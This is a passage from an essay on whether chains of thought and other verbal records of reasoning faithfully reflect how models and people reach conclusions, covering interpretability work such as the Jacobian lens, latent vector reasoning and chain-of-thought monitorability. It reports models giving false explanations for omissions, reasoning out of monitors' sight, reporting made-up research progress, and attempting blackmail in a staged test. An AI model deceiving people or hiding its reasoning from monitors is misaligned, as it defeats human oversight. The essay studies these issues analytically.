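The inserted text clearly changed the answers, which shows that a chain of thought can steer a model. But "I must avoid Einstein" is an order as well as a reason, so the experiment is weaker evidence of how much ordinary written reasoning steers a model.

Models that didn't state the real reason usually gave a false one. One model wrote that it had left Einstein out because he overshadows other scientists who also deserve a mention. People did much the same in the choice blindness experiment.

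Some of the admission rates may be too low. Hao and colleagues report 30,000 follow-up answers, one for every list with an inserted thought, so they seem to have included lists that still contained the item. R1 kept the item in 43.6% of the runs with a plausible reason, so it had no omission to explain in those runs. If none of them counted as admissions, R1 admitted the reason in about 63% of the others. The same correction raises its rate for hateful reasons only to about 7%. Models may also avoid repeating hateful statements for reasons unrelated to hiding their reasoning.

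The false explanations all came afterwards, in reply to a question. The chain of thought contained the sentence about Einstein, so anyone reading it would have seen why he was missing. The experiment therefore gives much more reason to distrust the explanations models give when asked than to distrust the chain of thought.

A model's internal states can also affect how it restates a request. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), researchers asked six models for a haiku on one subject while altering their internal states to suggest another, such as quarks or antibiotics. The change affected what all six said when they had to quote the request. A chain of thought that begins by restating the question could therefore contain an error that started in the model's layers, and the later steps might follow correctly from that error.

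### Why some work has to be written down

Korbak and colleagues give the strongest reason to think that the written steps often help produce the answer. They argue that if a calculation has more steps that each depend on the last than the model's layers can fit, it has to pass through the chain of thought.

Repeated squaring, for example, produces a sequence in which each number depends on the one before. Starting with 3 and keeping only the last two digits each time gives 9, 81, 61, 21 and 41. Researchers believe that with large enough numbers there is no general way to skip ahead. A model with a fixed number of layers can do only so many squarings before it has to write down a result.

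Two theoretical papers examine how written steps expand the range of problems a transformer can solve. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that, under certain assumptions about numerical precision, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only a very limited class of problems without a chain of thought. With *T* written steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit of *T* logic gates can. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) finds that the chain adds little power if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the problem's length, so that doubling the length adds a fixed number of steps, but adds much more if the number of steps grows in proportion to the length.

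Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, estimated how much a model can do between one readable token and the next. They counted the longest run of simple operations, such as adding two numbers, in which each needs the result of the one before. For Google's Gemma 3 27B the limit is at most

11,322 + 20 × log₂ *T*,

where *T* is the length of the text in tokens. At the model's maximum length this comes to 11,662, and doubling the length adds only 20. The total sounds enormous, but a single layer uses up hundreds of these operations, so it doesn't correspond to thousands of steps of reasoning.

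This argument fits the experiments fairly well. A question that tests recall needs few dependent steps, so the model's layers can compute the answer early. Questions in algebra and graduate-level science often need more steps, and the model tends to work out those answers as it writes.

However, a model may need so little calculation to choose which side to argue for that it never has to write down what influenced the choice, even if it needs every line of the argument that follows.

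### Text as working memory

The argument also doesn't guarantee that readers will understand what the model has to write. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, compare a model to someone in a room with a problem on a whiteboard, whose memory resets every ten seconds. Between resets, the person can read the board and add one word. They would write whatever helped them continue, which might be a bare result or a private abbreviation. On this view, the text is stored working state, like the numbers a computer program saves between steps, and isn't written to explain anything.

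The comparison also helps explain why models can settle on an answer early. Someone who recognises the problem at a glance will recognise it again after every reset, even if they haven't written the answer down. Levy and colleagues point out that a model likewise recreates the same internal states from the same text on every pass, so a conclusion it reached while processing the question remains available.

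Levy and colleagues' main example is a program that calculates the Catalan numbers, a sequence used in counting problems, and writes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. The program needs each number to get the next, but the list doesn't show how it got any of them. The researchers say nobody would call the list an explanation. That is true, but the list contains nothing false and is incomplete in the same way as "480 minus 72".

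A second, more troubling version of the program adds 10 to every number it writes and subtracts 10 whenever it reads one, so the list becomes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. The program works just as well, but anyone who takes the numbers literally will misunderstand it. Models could in principle use words in a similar way. Lanham and colleagues' rewording test is evidence against a code hidden in the phrasing, at least in their 2023 model, but a rewording that kept the numbers wouldn't disrupt a code like the program's. A reader might still notice such a code, because the written numbers would be wrong.

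### Reasoning in vectors

Some researchers have trained models to do part of their reasoning without words. Normally a model reduces the vector, or list of numbers, from its last layer to a single token. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes a method called Coconut, which instead feeds the vector back in as the next input. Because the model doesn't have to pick a word, one vector can in principle hold several possible next steps at once.

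*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) explains that Coconut's training gradually replaces parts of a written chain of thought with vectors. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) points out that this training scores only the visible text, such as the answer. The training therefore does not directly reward the model for keeping the vectors readable.

This shows that the argument from serial steps requires only that results can get back to the early layers, and vectors can carry them there just as words can. It is less clear that current models use their vectors this way. *The Weight of Silence* tested a chess model and argues that what the model had learned in training mattered more than the vectors it produced while working on a problem. If so, such a model can do well without carrying out a long chain of reasoning in vectors.

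Feeding vectors back into a model could still remove the limit that makes it write things down. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) found that the amount of step-by-step work open-weight models can do between readable tokens has grown slowly in recent years. They expect this to continue with ordinary transformers, but think that designs that feed vectors back could increase it greatly. However, *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) concludes that one new design, a Google model that produces text by diffusion, keeps most of the transparency of an ordinary chain of thought.

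The question became a public dispute in September 2026, when The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used "recurrent depth", meaning that it ran the same layers more than once before producing a token (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka noted that reusing layers may let a model write fewer intermediate steps, but that making the model larger has the same effect.

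Pachocki's figure is reassuring about the model's design but less so about how much the model can do without writing. According to Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026), the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition maths problems "entirely in its head". Both men could be right, because a model's depth sets only an upper limit on its unwritten reasoning, and a better model can do more within that limit. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models which are better at predicting text also reason better without a chain of thought. A newer model might therefore write the same steps as an older one even though only the older one needed them.

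## How much of a language model's internal state can be put into words?

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model's explanation described carrying the one, but it had computed the sum along parallel paths. One path estimated the sum's approximate size, and another worked out that it ended in 5, because 6 + 9 = 15. Combining an estimate in the nineties with a last digit of 5 gave 95.

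The model may have given the textbook method because it had no internal state that it could turn into words like "estimate" or "last digit", or it may have had such a state and not drawn on it. To tell these apart, researchers need a way to find out which of its states a model could put into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) proposed a method and tested it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

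### A lens for words the model might say

The logit lens treats the numbers in a middle layer as if they were in the last layer's format, which works badly in early layers. Gurnee and colleagues' Jacobian lens (J-lens) corrects for the difference in format by measuring how a change in the middle layer affects the last layer.

1. Run a text through the model and calculate how much a tiny change in each number at a middle layer would change each number at the last layer, for the current token and every later one. The resulting table of rates is called a Jacobian.
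2. Average these tables over many positions in 1,000 texts.
3. Multiply the state of interest by the average table. This estimates what such a state typically contributes to the last layer.
4. Apply the model's usual final stage, which gives every token a score, and read the tokens at the top of the list.

In symbols, let *h*(*t*) be the middle-layer state at token *t*, and *f*(*t′*) the last-layer state at the same token or a later one. Then

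*J* = average of ∂*f*(*t′*) / ∂*h*(*t*), for *t′* ≥ *t*,

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J* · *h*)).

Here *W* is the model's own table for scoring tokens, "norm" rescales the numbers, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities.

Suppose a state had only two numbers, 3 and 1. On average, a small increase in the first raises the score for "spider" by twice that increase, and a small increase in the second lowers the score by half that increase. Without the rescaling, the lens gives "spider" a score of 2 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 5.5. Real states have thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

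The averaging matters because a state can make a word more likely for reasons specific to one text. In a story about a spider, a state might raise the chance of "eight" only because the next sentence mentions legs. Over a thousand unrelated texts, such effects mostly cancel out, leaving the state's general tendency to make the model say a particular word now or later. A state with this tendency is a verbalizable representation. It resembles Price's felt readiness to speak, but the definition doesn't assume that the model feels anything.

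The lens gives each token a direction among the possible states of a layer, called a J-lens vector. There are more tokens than numbers in a state, so adding enough of these vectors together could produce any state. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the states made by adding positive multiples of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25. The verbalizable part of a state is the nearest point in the J-space, and subtracting that point from the state gives the rest.

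### Swapping soccer for rugby

In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, "Soccer" was high on the lens's list. When they replaced the soccer vector with an equal amount of the rugby vector, Claude said "Rugby".

They then compared the verbalizable part of the model's state for a concept with the rest. For France, for example, they could ask the model to tell them about the country, record its state just before it replied, and subtract the average state for 100 other concepts. The verbalizable part accounted for a median of only 6 to 7% of the variance in such states. They repeated the naming experiment with each part separately, making all the changes the same size.

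They also tried questions with an unspoken middle step, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The model has to get from webs to "spider" before it can answer "8", and replacing "spider" with "ant" changes the answer to "6". They built the states differently for these questions, and the verbalizable part typically accounted for 10 to 15% of the variance.

| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item: new item among the five likeliest words | Two-step question: new answer ranked first |
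|---|---|---|
| Pure J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| The verbalizable part | 59% | 61% |
| The rest | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with the J-space held at its original values | 0% | 6% |

The naming results follow partly from the method. The researchers looked for directions that make a model say certain words, so it isn't surprising that pushing along them changes what it says. Also, even when the new item was among the five most likely words, the model might not have said it.

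The two-step results are more informative because the model used "spider" without saying it. The method didn't guarantee that the states that make a model more likely to say "spider" would also be the ones it uses to count a spider's legs.

The last row is a little less decisive than it looks. Holding the J-space at its original values keeps the old concept in place, where it conflicts with the new one. The result shows that the rest of the state rarely overrides the verbalizable part when the two conflict, but the rest might still have an effect if the verbalizable part were inactive.

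A training experiment also suggests that what a model is ready to say affects what it does. Gurnee and colleagues stopped Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with ethical principles. They didn't train it on the tasks. Afterwards, without being asked to reflect, it reported more honestly on work in which an agent had fabricated a software bug, and its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the vectors for 176 words connected with ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, but had no effect on the model without this training.

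### Using the past tense without "past"

A model can use information correctly without having it in a form it can put into words. In one test, Claude read a passage whose next word had to fit the past tense. When Claude had to predict that word, it got the tense right, but "past" never appeared near the top of the lens's list. When it had to say when the events took place, "past" appeared while it was reading the same passage.

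Line lengths gave a similar result. When Claude continued a passage with line breaks, it started new lines at about the right point, and no numbers appeared in the lens's list. Swapping all counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. But when the researchers asked for the count, Claude answered "46", numbers appeared in the list, and the same swap changed the answer to "65".

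Asking a model about a state can therefore make that state verbalizable. The resulting report can still be true, as the answer "46" was. But a model's ability to answer a question about some information is poor evidence that the information was in words, or close to words, while the model was using it.

A word can also appear in the lens's list without affecting the output. When Claude read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the list whether Claude was naming the language, answering a question that depended on the language, or continuing the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" made Claude call the passage French and name Victor Hugo as a famous author in the language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. So anyone using the lens to check a record also needs to change the listed word and see whether the output changes.

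Gurnee and colleagues then suppressed the J-space more broadly by removing the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each token, except those for words the model was about to say. Claude still wrote fluently, and it judged the sentiment of texts and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. But its accuracy on two-step questions fell close to zero at the heaviest setting, and it translated, summarised and wrote sonnets much worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5 did with its J-space intact.

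Claude's performance on school maths problems fell much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. The researchers suggest that the written steps held results that the J-space would otherwise have held. This fits Korbak and colleagues' view of the chain of thought as working memory. It also suggests that some of what a model doesn't write down is in a form quite close to words.

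### Why 6% of the variance isn't 6% of the thought

Variance here measures the size of a part of the state and doesn't directly measure how much that part matters. The figure of 6 to 7% therefore doesn't show that about 93% of a model's thinking is beyond words.

Variance is proportional to the square of length. A part with 6.5% of the variance of a concept's whole state therefore has about a quarter of its length, since the square root of 0.065 is about 0.255. Both descriptions are equally accurate, but "a quarter of the length" sounds much less dramatic.

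Neither figure measures how important the verbalizable part is. Although it is small, the table shows that it changed the answers to two-step questions about twice as often as everything else combined. Much of the remainder seems to concern grammar and other routine processing, which few people would call thought.

The share of the state that counts as verbalizable also depends on the tool. A lens that could detect more concepts would probably give a larger share for the same model. The success rates of the swaps measure how often a particular change worked on a particular set of questions, not what share of thought is verbalizable.

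### What a list of words leaves out

The J-lens can name only concepts that have a token of their own. "Prompt injection", the trick of hiding instructions in text that a model will read, shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to put them together. A concept without a short name may not show up at all.

In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), which Anthropic invited, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues argue that the J-space may only approximate the states that matter. The model's vocabulary has separate tokens for "dog", "DOG" and the French "chien", but may have none for "sheepdog". The model might also distinguish a dog that bites from one that is bitten, which a list of single words could not show. They accept that some states are especially available for reasoning and report, but think it is less clear that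 these states form a single system.

The missing connections between words matter most for a record of reasoning. Suppose a model is given a professor's opinion in favour of option C, and the lens returns "professor", "C" and "wrong". The model may have rejected the professor's opinion, or it may have decided that its own first answer was wrong and followed the professor. The list is the same in both cases, so a reader could easily assume whichever explanation they expected.

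Similarly, the lens can show intermediate results without showing how the model computed them. As Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers, before the model had written anything. This helps explain how a model can settle on an answer early, but it doesn't show how the model added 4 and 17. For 36 + 59, the lens might well show "95" and nothing about the two paths. People, too, can give the answer to a multiplication they know by heart without being able to say how they got it.

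Words may also seem so central because the method looks for dispositions to say words, and so will find them whatever else is there. Gurnee and colleagues accept that their account may be incomplete in this way, but suggest another explanation. A language model can act only by producing tokens, so storing results in a format close to tokens may be efficient. They predict that models able to produce images could develop a visual part of the J-space. Looking for one would be a good test of this explanation.

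### How well does the lens hold up?

Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of language models, reviewed the work at Anthropic's invitation. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), published on the forum LessWrong, he accepted the central claim that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory, and that the lens gives some access to it.

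Nanda was most sceptical about cases with a simpler explanation. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might reach "Paris" by combining a general idea of Frenchness with the idea of a capital city, without first working out "France". Swapping "France" would then change the answer only because "France" and "Paris" have similar directions. Gurnee and colleagues had checked for this and found that swapping the middle step took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer. Nanda thought this made the simpler explanation unlikely for Claude.

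Nanda's own replication, on the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B, gave less clear results. Swapping words had a weak effect on what the model reported. On two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the middle step, so the simpler explanation may be correct for those questions. The tests on rhyming and arithmetic failed, but those on translation and misspelt words succeeded. Nanda says he replicated the core claims, which seems a little generous for such mixed results. He suggests the failures may come from errors in the experiments or from Qwen being a weaker model.

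The J-lens worked less well when tried on GPT-2, a far smaller model from 2019. It was worse than the ordinary logit lens at identifying the model's next word in all 11 layers tested in the smallest version, and in 22 of 23 in the next size up. The J-lens isn't meant for predicting the next word, but it also did worse on the words that came up to five places later. The logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, and such a small model may have little working memory to find. The failure is therefore weak evidence about Claude, but a good reason to test the lens on each new model before relying on it.

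Nanda expects the lens to be most useful for suggesting explanations that investigators hadn't thought of. In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results, including a claim that Anthropic had disbanded a research team. The model's reply ignored them and reported made-up research progress. The lens's list had included "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggested that the model had interpreted the results as an attack. Nanda said he wouldn't have thought of that explanation himself. He also expects many false alarms, so a suspicious word needs further investigation.

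In their part of the invited commentary, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache were more enthusiastic and called the work a landmark. They helped develop the theory behind it, in which information becomes conscious when a shared "workspace" makes it available to many specialised parts of the brain. They see the J-space as similar to this workspace, though a transformer lacks the loops of activity that keep a thought going in the brain.

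About 25 vectors can be active in the J-space at once, compared with the three or four items people can usually hold in working memory. But many of the 25 represent aspects of the same idea. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words were present at a time across all layers, and one or two in any single layer.

Dehaene and Naccache also compare the addition example to choice blindness, since both involve a fluent account that doesn't match what happened. They suspect the J-space has the same weakness, but say that nobody has documented this well enough yet. If they are right, even a perfect reading of the J-space could give a false picture of how a model adds.

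### Knowing that a problem has no solution

Models can also fail to express something their internal states seem to register. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026) gave seven models 313 solvable maths problems and 1,102 versions made unsolvable by removing information or adding a contradiction. The models often invented solutions to the unsolvable problems.

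The researchers trained one probe to predict from a model's internal states whether a problem was solvable, and another to predict whether the model wrote as if it were solvable. Both probes did better than chance on every model, and they relied on different directions in the model's states. When a model invented a solution instead of declining to give one, the second signal changed more than the first. Warning the model that a problem might be unsolvable also mostly changed the second signal.

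Xiros and colleagues conclude that models often have the knowledge and fail to express it. This may be right, but they trained the "knowledge" probe on the correct answers, not on anything the model did. The probe could be detecting a signal that a number is missing, even if the model never uses that signal. Even if the conclusion holds, it doesn't explain the addition example, where the model would be failing to express a method, not a simple fact such as "this can't be solved".

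### Comparing states with the written chain

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, used the J-lens to judge whether chains of thought are faithful. Their system, VERITAS, starts from questions for which they had both a faithful and an unfaithful chain. They divided each chain into five segments and, at every layer, found the words whose vectors best matched the difference between faithful and unfaithful chains. On one set of questions, faithful chains were associated with words such as "text", "provided" and "assess". A simple classifier then sorted new chains by the strength of these words and how that strength changed through the layers and along the chain.

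Averaged over five datasets, VERITAS scored 0.749 with one model's states and 0.737 with another's, where guessing would score 0.5. The best competing methods scored 0.655 and 0.644. Results ranged from 0.884 on chains influenced by misleading hints to 0.621 on hard biomedical questions. In a plot of one dataset, the internal states and the words of the chain moved more similarly in faithful chains, especially near the end.

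These results are useful but don't quite show what the title suggests. Wang and colleagues fed finished reasoning chains, most of them written by other models, to two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, and read those two models' internal states. VERITAS therefore mostly measures how one model responds to another's reasoning, rather than what happens inside a model as it writes its own.

Another problem is that the labels in the dataset with misleading hints depend on something visible in the text. A chain counted as faithful if it acknowledged relying on the hint, which anyone who knows the hint can check. Two versions of a language-model judge asked to do this scored only 0.581 and 0.425, but both judges were small, and a stronger one might close much of the gap. The researchers advise treating the output of VERITAS as a diagnostic aid, not as the truth about a model's reasoning.

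### Do these tools escape the problem?

The J-lens turns a state into words by a fixed calculation, so it can't substitute the explanation people expect to hear, such as carrying the one, as the model's own account can. It can still miss a concept or produce a meaningless word, and a reader can turn its list of words into a plausible story, as with "professor", "C" and "wrong".

Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described in May 2026, turn a state into ordinary text and then try to rebuild the original numbers from that text alone. If the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, the text must have carried most of the information. The text can be a full sentence, such as "the model has noticed the professor's opinion and is rejecting it", which removes the ambiguity of a bare list.

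Such descriptions may also be unfaithful. Gurnee and colleagues warn that they take more computation to produce and may include invented details. A close reconstruction doesn't rule this out, because the part of the system that rebuilds the numbers could ignore those details. If a state about whales were described as "a captain called Tom is hunting whales", for example, that part might ignore the captain. The two parts could also come to use a word in a private sense, as in the program that wrote every Catalan number with 10 added. Nanda thinks the method works fairly well, but isn't fully convinced that it can detect when a model suspects it is being tested.

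With any of these tools, researchers can test the words by changing the state, which they can't do with a person's explanation. If "spider" is on the list and swapping it for "ant" changes the model's answer from 8 to 6, the word was a good description of something the model used. The results still need careful interpretation. When Gurnee and colleagues removed words such as "fake" and "fictional" from Claude's states in a staged test, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. They took this to show that recognising the test had helped to restrain it. Nanda replied that the change may have worked partly by stopping Claude from writing those words in its reasoning, which would have affected what it did next.

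A successful swap also shows only that one word mattered, not that the list is complete. Lindsey and colleagues found the two paths in the addition example by tracing which parts of the model affected which others, not by reading a list of words. They then described one path as estimating the size of the sum and the other as finding its last digit. Their description is short and in ordinary English, so the model's method can be put into words, even though the model described a different method when asked.

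## If thought exceeds its words, is a verbal record of reasoning untrustworthy?

Researchers could describe how Claude added 36 and 59 because they could trace the process inside it. People who read a judge's reasons or a pupil's working usually have only the words. Someone impressed by Price's overflow might argue that they shouldn't trust those words:

1. People who are reasoning grasp more than they have in symbols at the time.
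2. The record keeps only the symbols.
3. Some of what the record leaves out helped to produce the conclusion.
4. So the record doesn't show how they reached the conclusion.

### What the argument proves

People grasp more than they have in words at any one moment. Even a sceptic who attributes the extra to memory accepts that it affects what people say next, and the argument relies on Price only for this point.

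A verbal record may not match the symbols used in thinking. It omits images and gestures, which Price counted as symbols, and it can include things the original symbols left out. For example, someone who jotted down "480 − 72" while working out 17 × 24 can add afterwards that they had rounded 17 up to 20. They might misremember, but they can also get it right, even if their thought exceeded its words.

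The things a record of reasoning omits, such as knowing how to subtract, nearly always helped to produce the answer. But this makes the record untrustworthy only if showing how the answer was reached means showing everything, and no record could meet that standard. A ship's log that gives the position at noon each day omits most of the voyage, yet anyone can tell from it whether the ship went round Africa or through Suez.

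An incomplete record is false only if the writer presents it as complete or names causes that had no effect. Suppose the committee member opposed the car park partly out of worry about Mill Road and partly because of a grudge against the developer. The statement "I objected because it would move the parking to Mill Road" would be true, but adding "That was my only reason" would be false. People could make either kind of false statement even if all their thoughts were in words.

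Readers often assume that the reasons a writer gives are the only ones, though writers seldom say so. When a judge publishes reasons for a ruling, the parties naturally assume those reasons decided the case. Leaving out a reason can therefore mislead people even when every sentence is true.

### Which omissions matter

One way to judge an omission is to ask whether learning about it would change what a reader thinks of the conclusion or what they expect the writer to decide next time.

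Background knowledge that the reader shares usually passes this test. Nobody needs a pupil to explain why three 24s are 72. But people can lose that shared background surprisingly quickly. In *The Psychology of Invention in the Mathematical Field* (1945), the mathematician Hadamard described writing equations incompletely and arranging them in odd positions, like actors on a stage, so that he could see how they looked. If he came back to his own sheet the next day, it was "dead" to him, and he usually threw it away and started again, keeping only formulas he had fully verified.

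A hunch matters more when it decides the outcome. A prominent doctor told Hadamard that he diagnosed patients without words, though he used words in theoretical work. Suppose a doctor like this orders a scan mainly because the patient looks wrong somehow, and writes "abdominal pain, mild fever". The patient has both symptoms, and both contributed to the decision. But a colleague reading the notes might conclude that these symptoms are enough to justify a scan, and start scanning everyone with a stomach bug. The doctor could prevent this by adding "looks more ill than I can explain", because people can record that they had a hunch even if they can't say what prompted it.

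The most damaging omission is probably an unwelcome motive, such as a judge's dislike of the defendant. Overflow doesn't explain this omission well, because "I disliked him" is only three words. The judge may be ashamed of the dislike or may not have noticed its influence. Language models that omitted a professor's opinion from their reasoning could have mentioned it just as briefly. So the worst omissions are often things that would have been easy to say, and they would be a problem even if Price were wrong about overflow.

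### Checking a conclusion and learning how someone reached it

In *Experience and Prediction*, the philosopher of science Reichenbach (1938) distinguished how a thinker finds a theorem from how they present it to the public. He called these the context of discovery and the context of justification. Richardson (2006) explains that Reichenbach drew the distinction to separate the theory of knowledge from psychology.

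Reichenbach thought real thinking is vague and often skips whole groups of steps that a full explanation would need. A philosopher who wants to know whether a conclusion is justified therefore builds a "rational reconstruction", which starts and ends where the thinker did but replaces the steps in between with ones a critic could defend. He thought it was never fair to object to a reconstruction on the grounds that nobody actually thought that way.

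Hadamard tells a story that illustrates the difference. The American mathematician Leonard Dickson's mother and her sister were rivals in geometry at school, and one evening neither could solve a problem. That night Dickson's mother dreamed about it and began explaining the solution aloud in her sleep. Her sister got up and took notes. In class the next morning, the sister had the right solution and Dickson's mother didn't. A teacher could have checked the sister's proof line by line and correctly accepted it, while being completely wrong about how she found it.

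So the argument that thought exceeds its words hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether a conclusion is correct. Even the pupil who falsely claims to have checked 17 × 24 by long multiplication has given the teacher enough to confirm that the answer is 408.

Reichenbach didn't separate the two contexts completely. He said that a reconstruction must correspond to the actual thinking, and that people who see one feel they only now understand what they meant. It is hard to see how close the correspondence can be when the real intermediate steps are gone. That feeling is no better evidence than the seminar participant's was.

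How well the separation works also depends on the subject. If a mathematician fails to prove a theorem twenty times and then succeeds, the failures don't make the proof weaker. In statistics, though, unreported failures can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose a researcher tests twenty useless drugs, each with a 5% chance of looking effective by luck. The chance that at least one looks effective is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the researcher publishes only that result, every figure in the paper may be correct, but readers will greatly overestimate the evidence. To judge the conclusion, they need to know how the researcher arrived at it.

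A court ruling is more like the drug trial than the theorem. A judge may rely on things that readers never saw, such as how a witness behaved, and has to decide how much weight to give each. Readers can check the law, but they have to trust that the judge weighed the rest honestly.

### How mathematicians say they think

Readers can check a proof without knowing its history, so mathematicians can leave most of that history out. Hadamard's book gives some idea of how much they omit. In it, he describes what went through his mind during a classic proof that there is always a larger prime, using the example of a prime greater than 11.

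| Step in the proof | What Hadamard pictured |
|---|---|
| Take the primes up to 11: 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 | A confused mass |
| Multiply them together, which gives 2,310 | A point some distance from the mass |
| Add 1, which gives 2,311 | A second point just beyond the first |
| If 2,311 isn't prime, some prime divides it. That prime can't be one of the five, since each leaves a remainder of 1, so it is greater than 11 | A place between the mass and the first point |

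2,311 is prime, so the prime the proof produces isn't where Hadamard pictured it. This does no harm, because he used the picture to hold the steps together and see the argument as a whole, not to supply any of them. He thought such pictures had to be vague, since a precise one might mislead him.

He also asked mathematicians born or living in America how they thought. Practically all of them said that they avoided both words and algebraic signs and used vague images, mostly visual. The few exceptions included George Birkhoff, who pictured algebraic symbols and worked with them, and Norbert Wiener, who sometimes thought in words. George Pólya found that a well-chosen word often came at about the same time as the decisive idea and helped him remember it. Albert Einstein wrote that words seemed to play no part in his thinking. He combined images, some visual and some "of muscular type", and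 had to search laboriously for words later.

This evidence has weaknesses. Hadamard doesn't say how many people he asked, and he had strong views. When he read in a newspaper that ideas exist only through words, he felt that the writer's ideas must be poor. He also thought that words were probably present at the edge of his own awareness when he did mathematics. Since images are symbols too, the mathematicians' reports suggest thinking without words rather than thinking without symbols. Still, he reported answers that didn't suit him, and it would be surprising if so many mathematicians were wrong about how they mostly worked.

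A printed version of the prime number proof contains none of Hadamard's blobs and points. Someone checking the proof doesn't need them, but a student may miss a good deal without them. Hadamard felt that he hadn't understood an argument, however complicated, until he could grasp it as a single idea, and a student can verify every line without doing so. Some authors help with this even when the logic doesn't require it. David Hilbert designed his treatise on geometry so that no step depends on a picture, but he put diagrams on practically every page.

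Writing out a proof can also test the ideas behind it. Henri Poincaré, whose lecture on mathematical discovery inspired Hadamard's book, reported that ideas often came to him with a feeling of complete certainty. The feeling was usually right but sometimes wrong, especially about ideas that came to him in bed, so he had to check them consciously, and the checking could change what he did next. He first thought that a certain class of functions couldn't exist, but during a sleepless night he found that they did, and his later work on them started from that result.

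Sometimes a written proof establishes something its author can't yet accept, which is almost the reverse of overflow. Georg Cantor said of one of his own results, "I see it, but I do not believe it." In such cases the written proof is a large part of how the mathematician reached the conclusion, so the argument from overflow is weaker than it would be if people wrote proofs only after they had finished thinking.

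A machine-checked proof shows that a result is correct, however it was found. *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (Aaronson, 2026) describes such a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a claim about how hard it is to solve some problems even approximately.

But a certificate covers only the version the computer checked. In September 2026 OpenAI released a 166-page solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow, along with a version for the proof checker Lean. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean version doesn't match the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If Hansen is right, mathematicians can rely on the result, but the argument they read in the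 paper isn't the one the computer checked.

People may not learn much from reading an AI's proof. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. People may need someone else to explain it. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz did this for the Unique Games proof, in talks that gave other researchers her own "mental map" of it. Her map could explain very well why the proof works without resembling anything the model did to find it.

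### Can an invented reason become a real one?

If a judge rules against a defendant out of dislike and then thinks of a point of law to justify the ruling, that point of law is a false account of how the judge decided. But it may influence the judge's next ruling. The psychologist Cushman (2020) argues in *Rationalization is rational* that people invent reasons for what they have done, partly because those reasons can improve their later thinking.

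One of Cushman's examples is a woman who instinctively recoils from a snake without knowing that many snakes are venomous. To explain her reaction, she decides that snakes are dangerous. The explanation is false, since the instinct didn't depend on that belief. But the belief is true, and she can now use it in her reasoning, for instance when deciding to warn other people. Cushman calls such an explanation a "useful fiction". On his view, she has created a new reason for recoiling rather than discovered a hidden one.

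There is some evidence that people do adopt reasons in this way. Cushman describes an experiment in which researchers tricked people into thinking they had made a subliminal choice between two holiday destinations, such as Thailand and Greece. Believing they had chosen a destination made people like it more. In an ordinary choice, people might be revealing a slight preference they already had, but here the choice wasn't real.

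It is harder to show that the new beliefs and preferences are any good. Cushman argues that evolution shapes instincts, rewards shape habits and cultures select useful norms, so all of these contain information that people can extract by explaining their own behaviour. But a fake choice contains no information about Greece. Even a useful norm can mislead. In Fiji, a taboo stops pregnant and nursing women from eating certain kinds of seafood, most of which are toxic. A woman who concludes from her own avoidance that all of them are dangerous will be wrong about the harmless ones.

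Cushman claims only that rationalization is useful on average, so it can still harm people who appear before the judge. Suppose the judge explains the ruling by saying that defendants who show no remorse are likely to reoffend, and then comes to believe it. Later rulings may really depend on this principle, and written reasons that cite it would then be faithful, even though the principle began as an excuse. Putting the principle in writing also lets an appeal court ask whether it is true.

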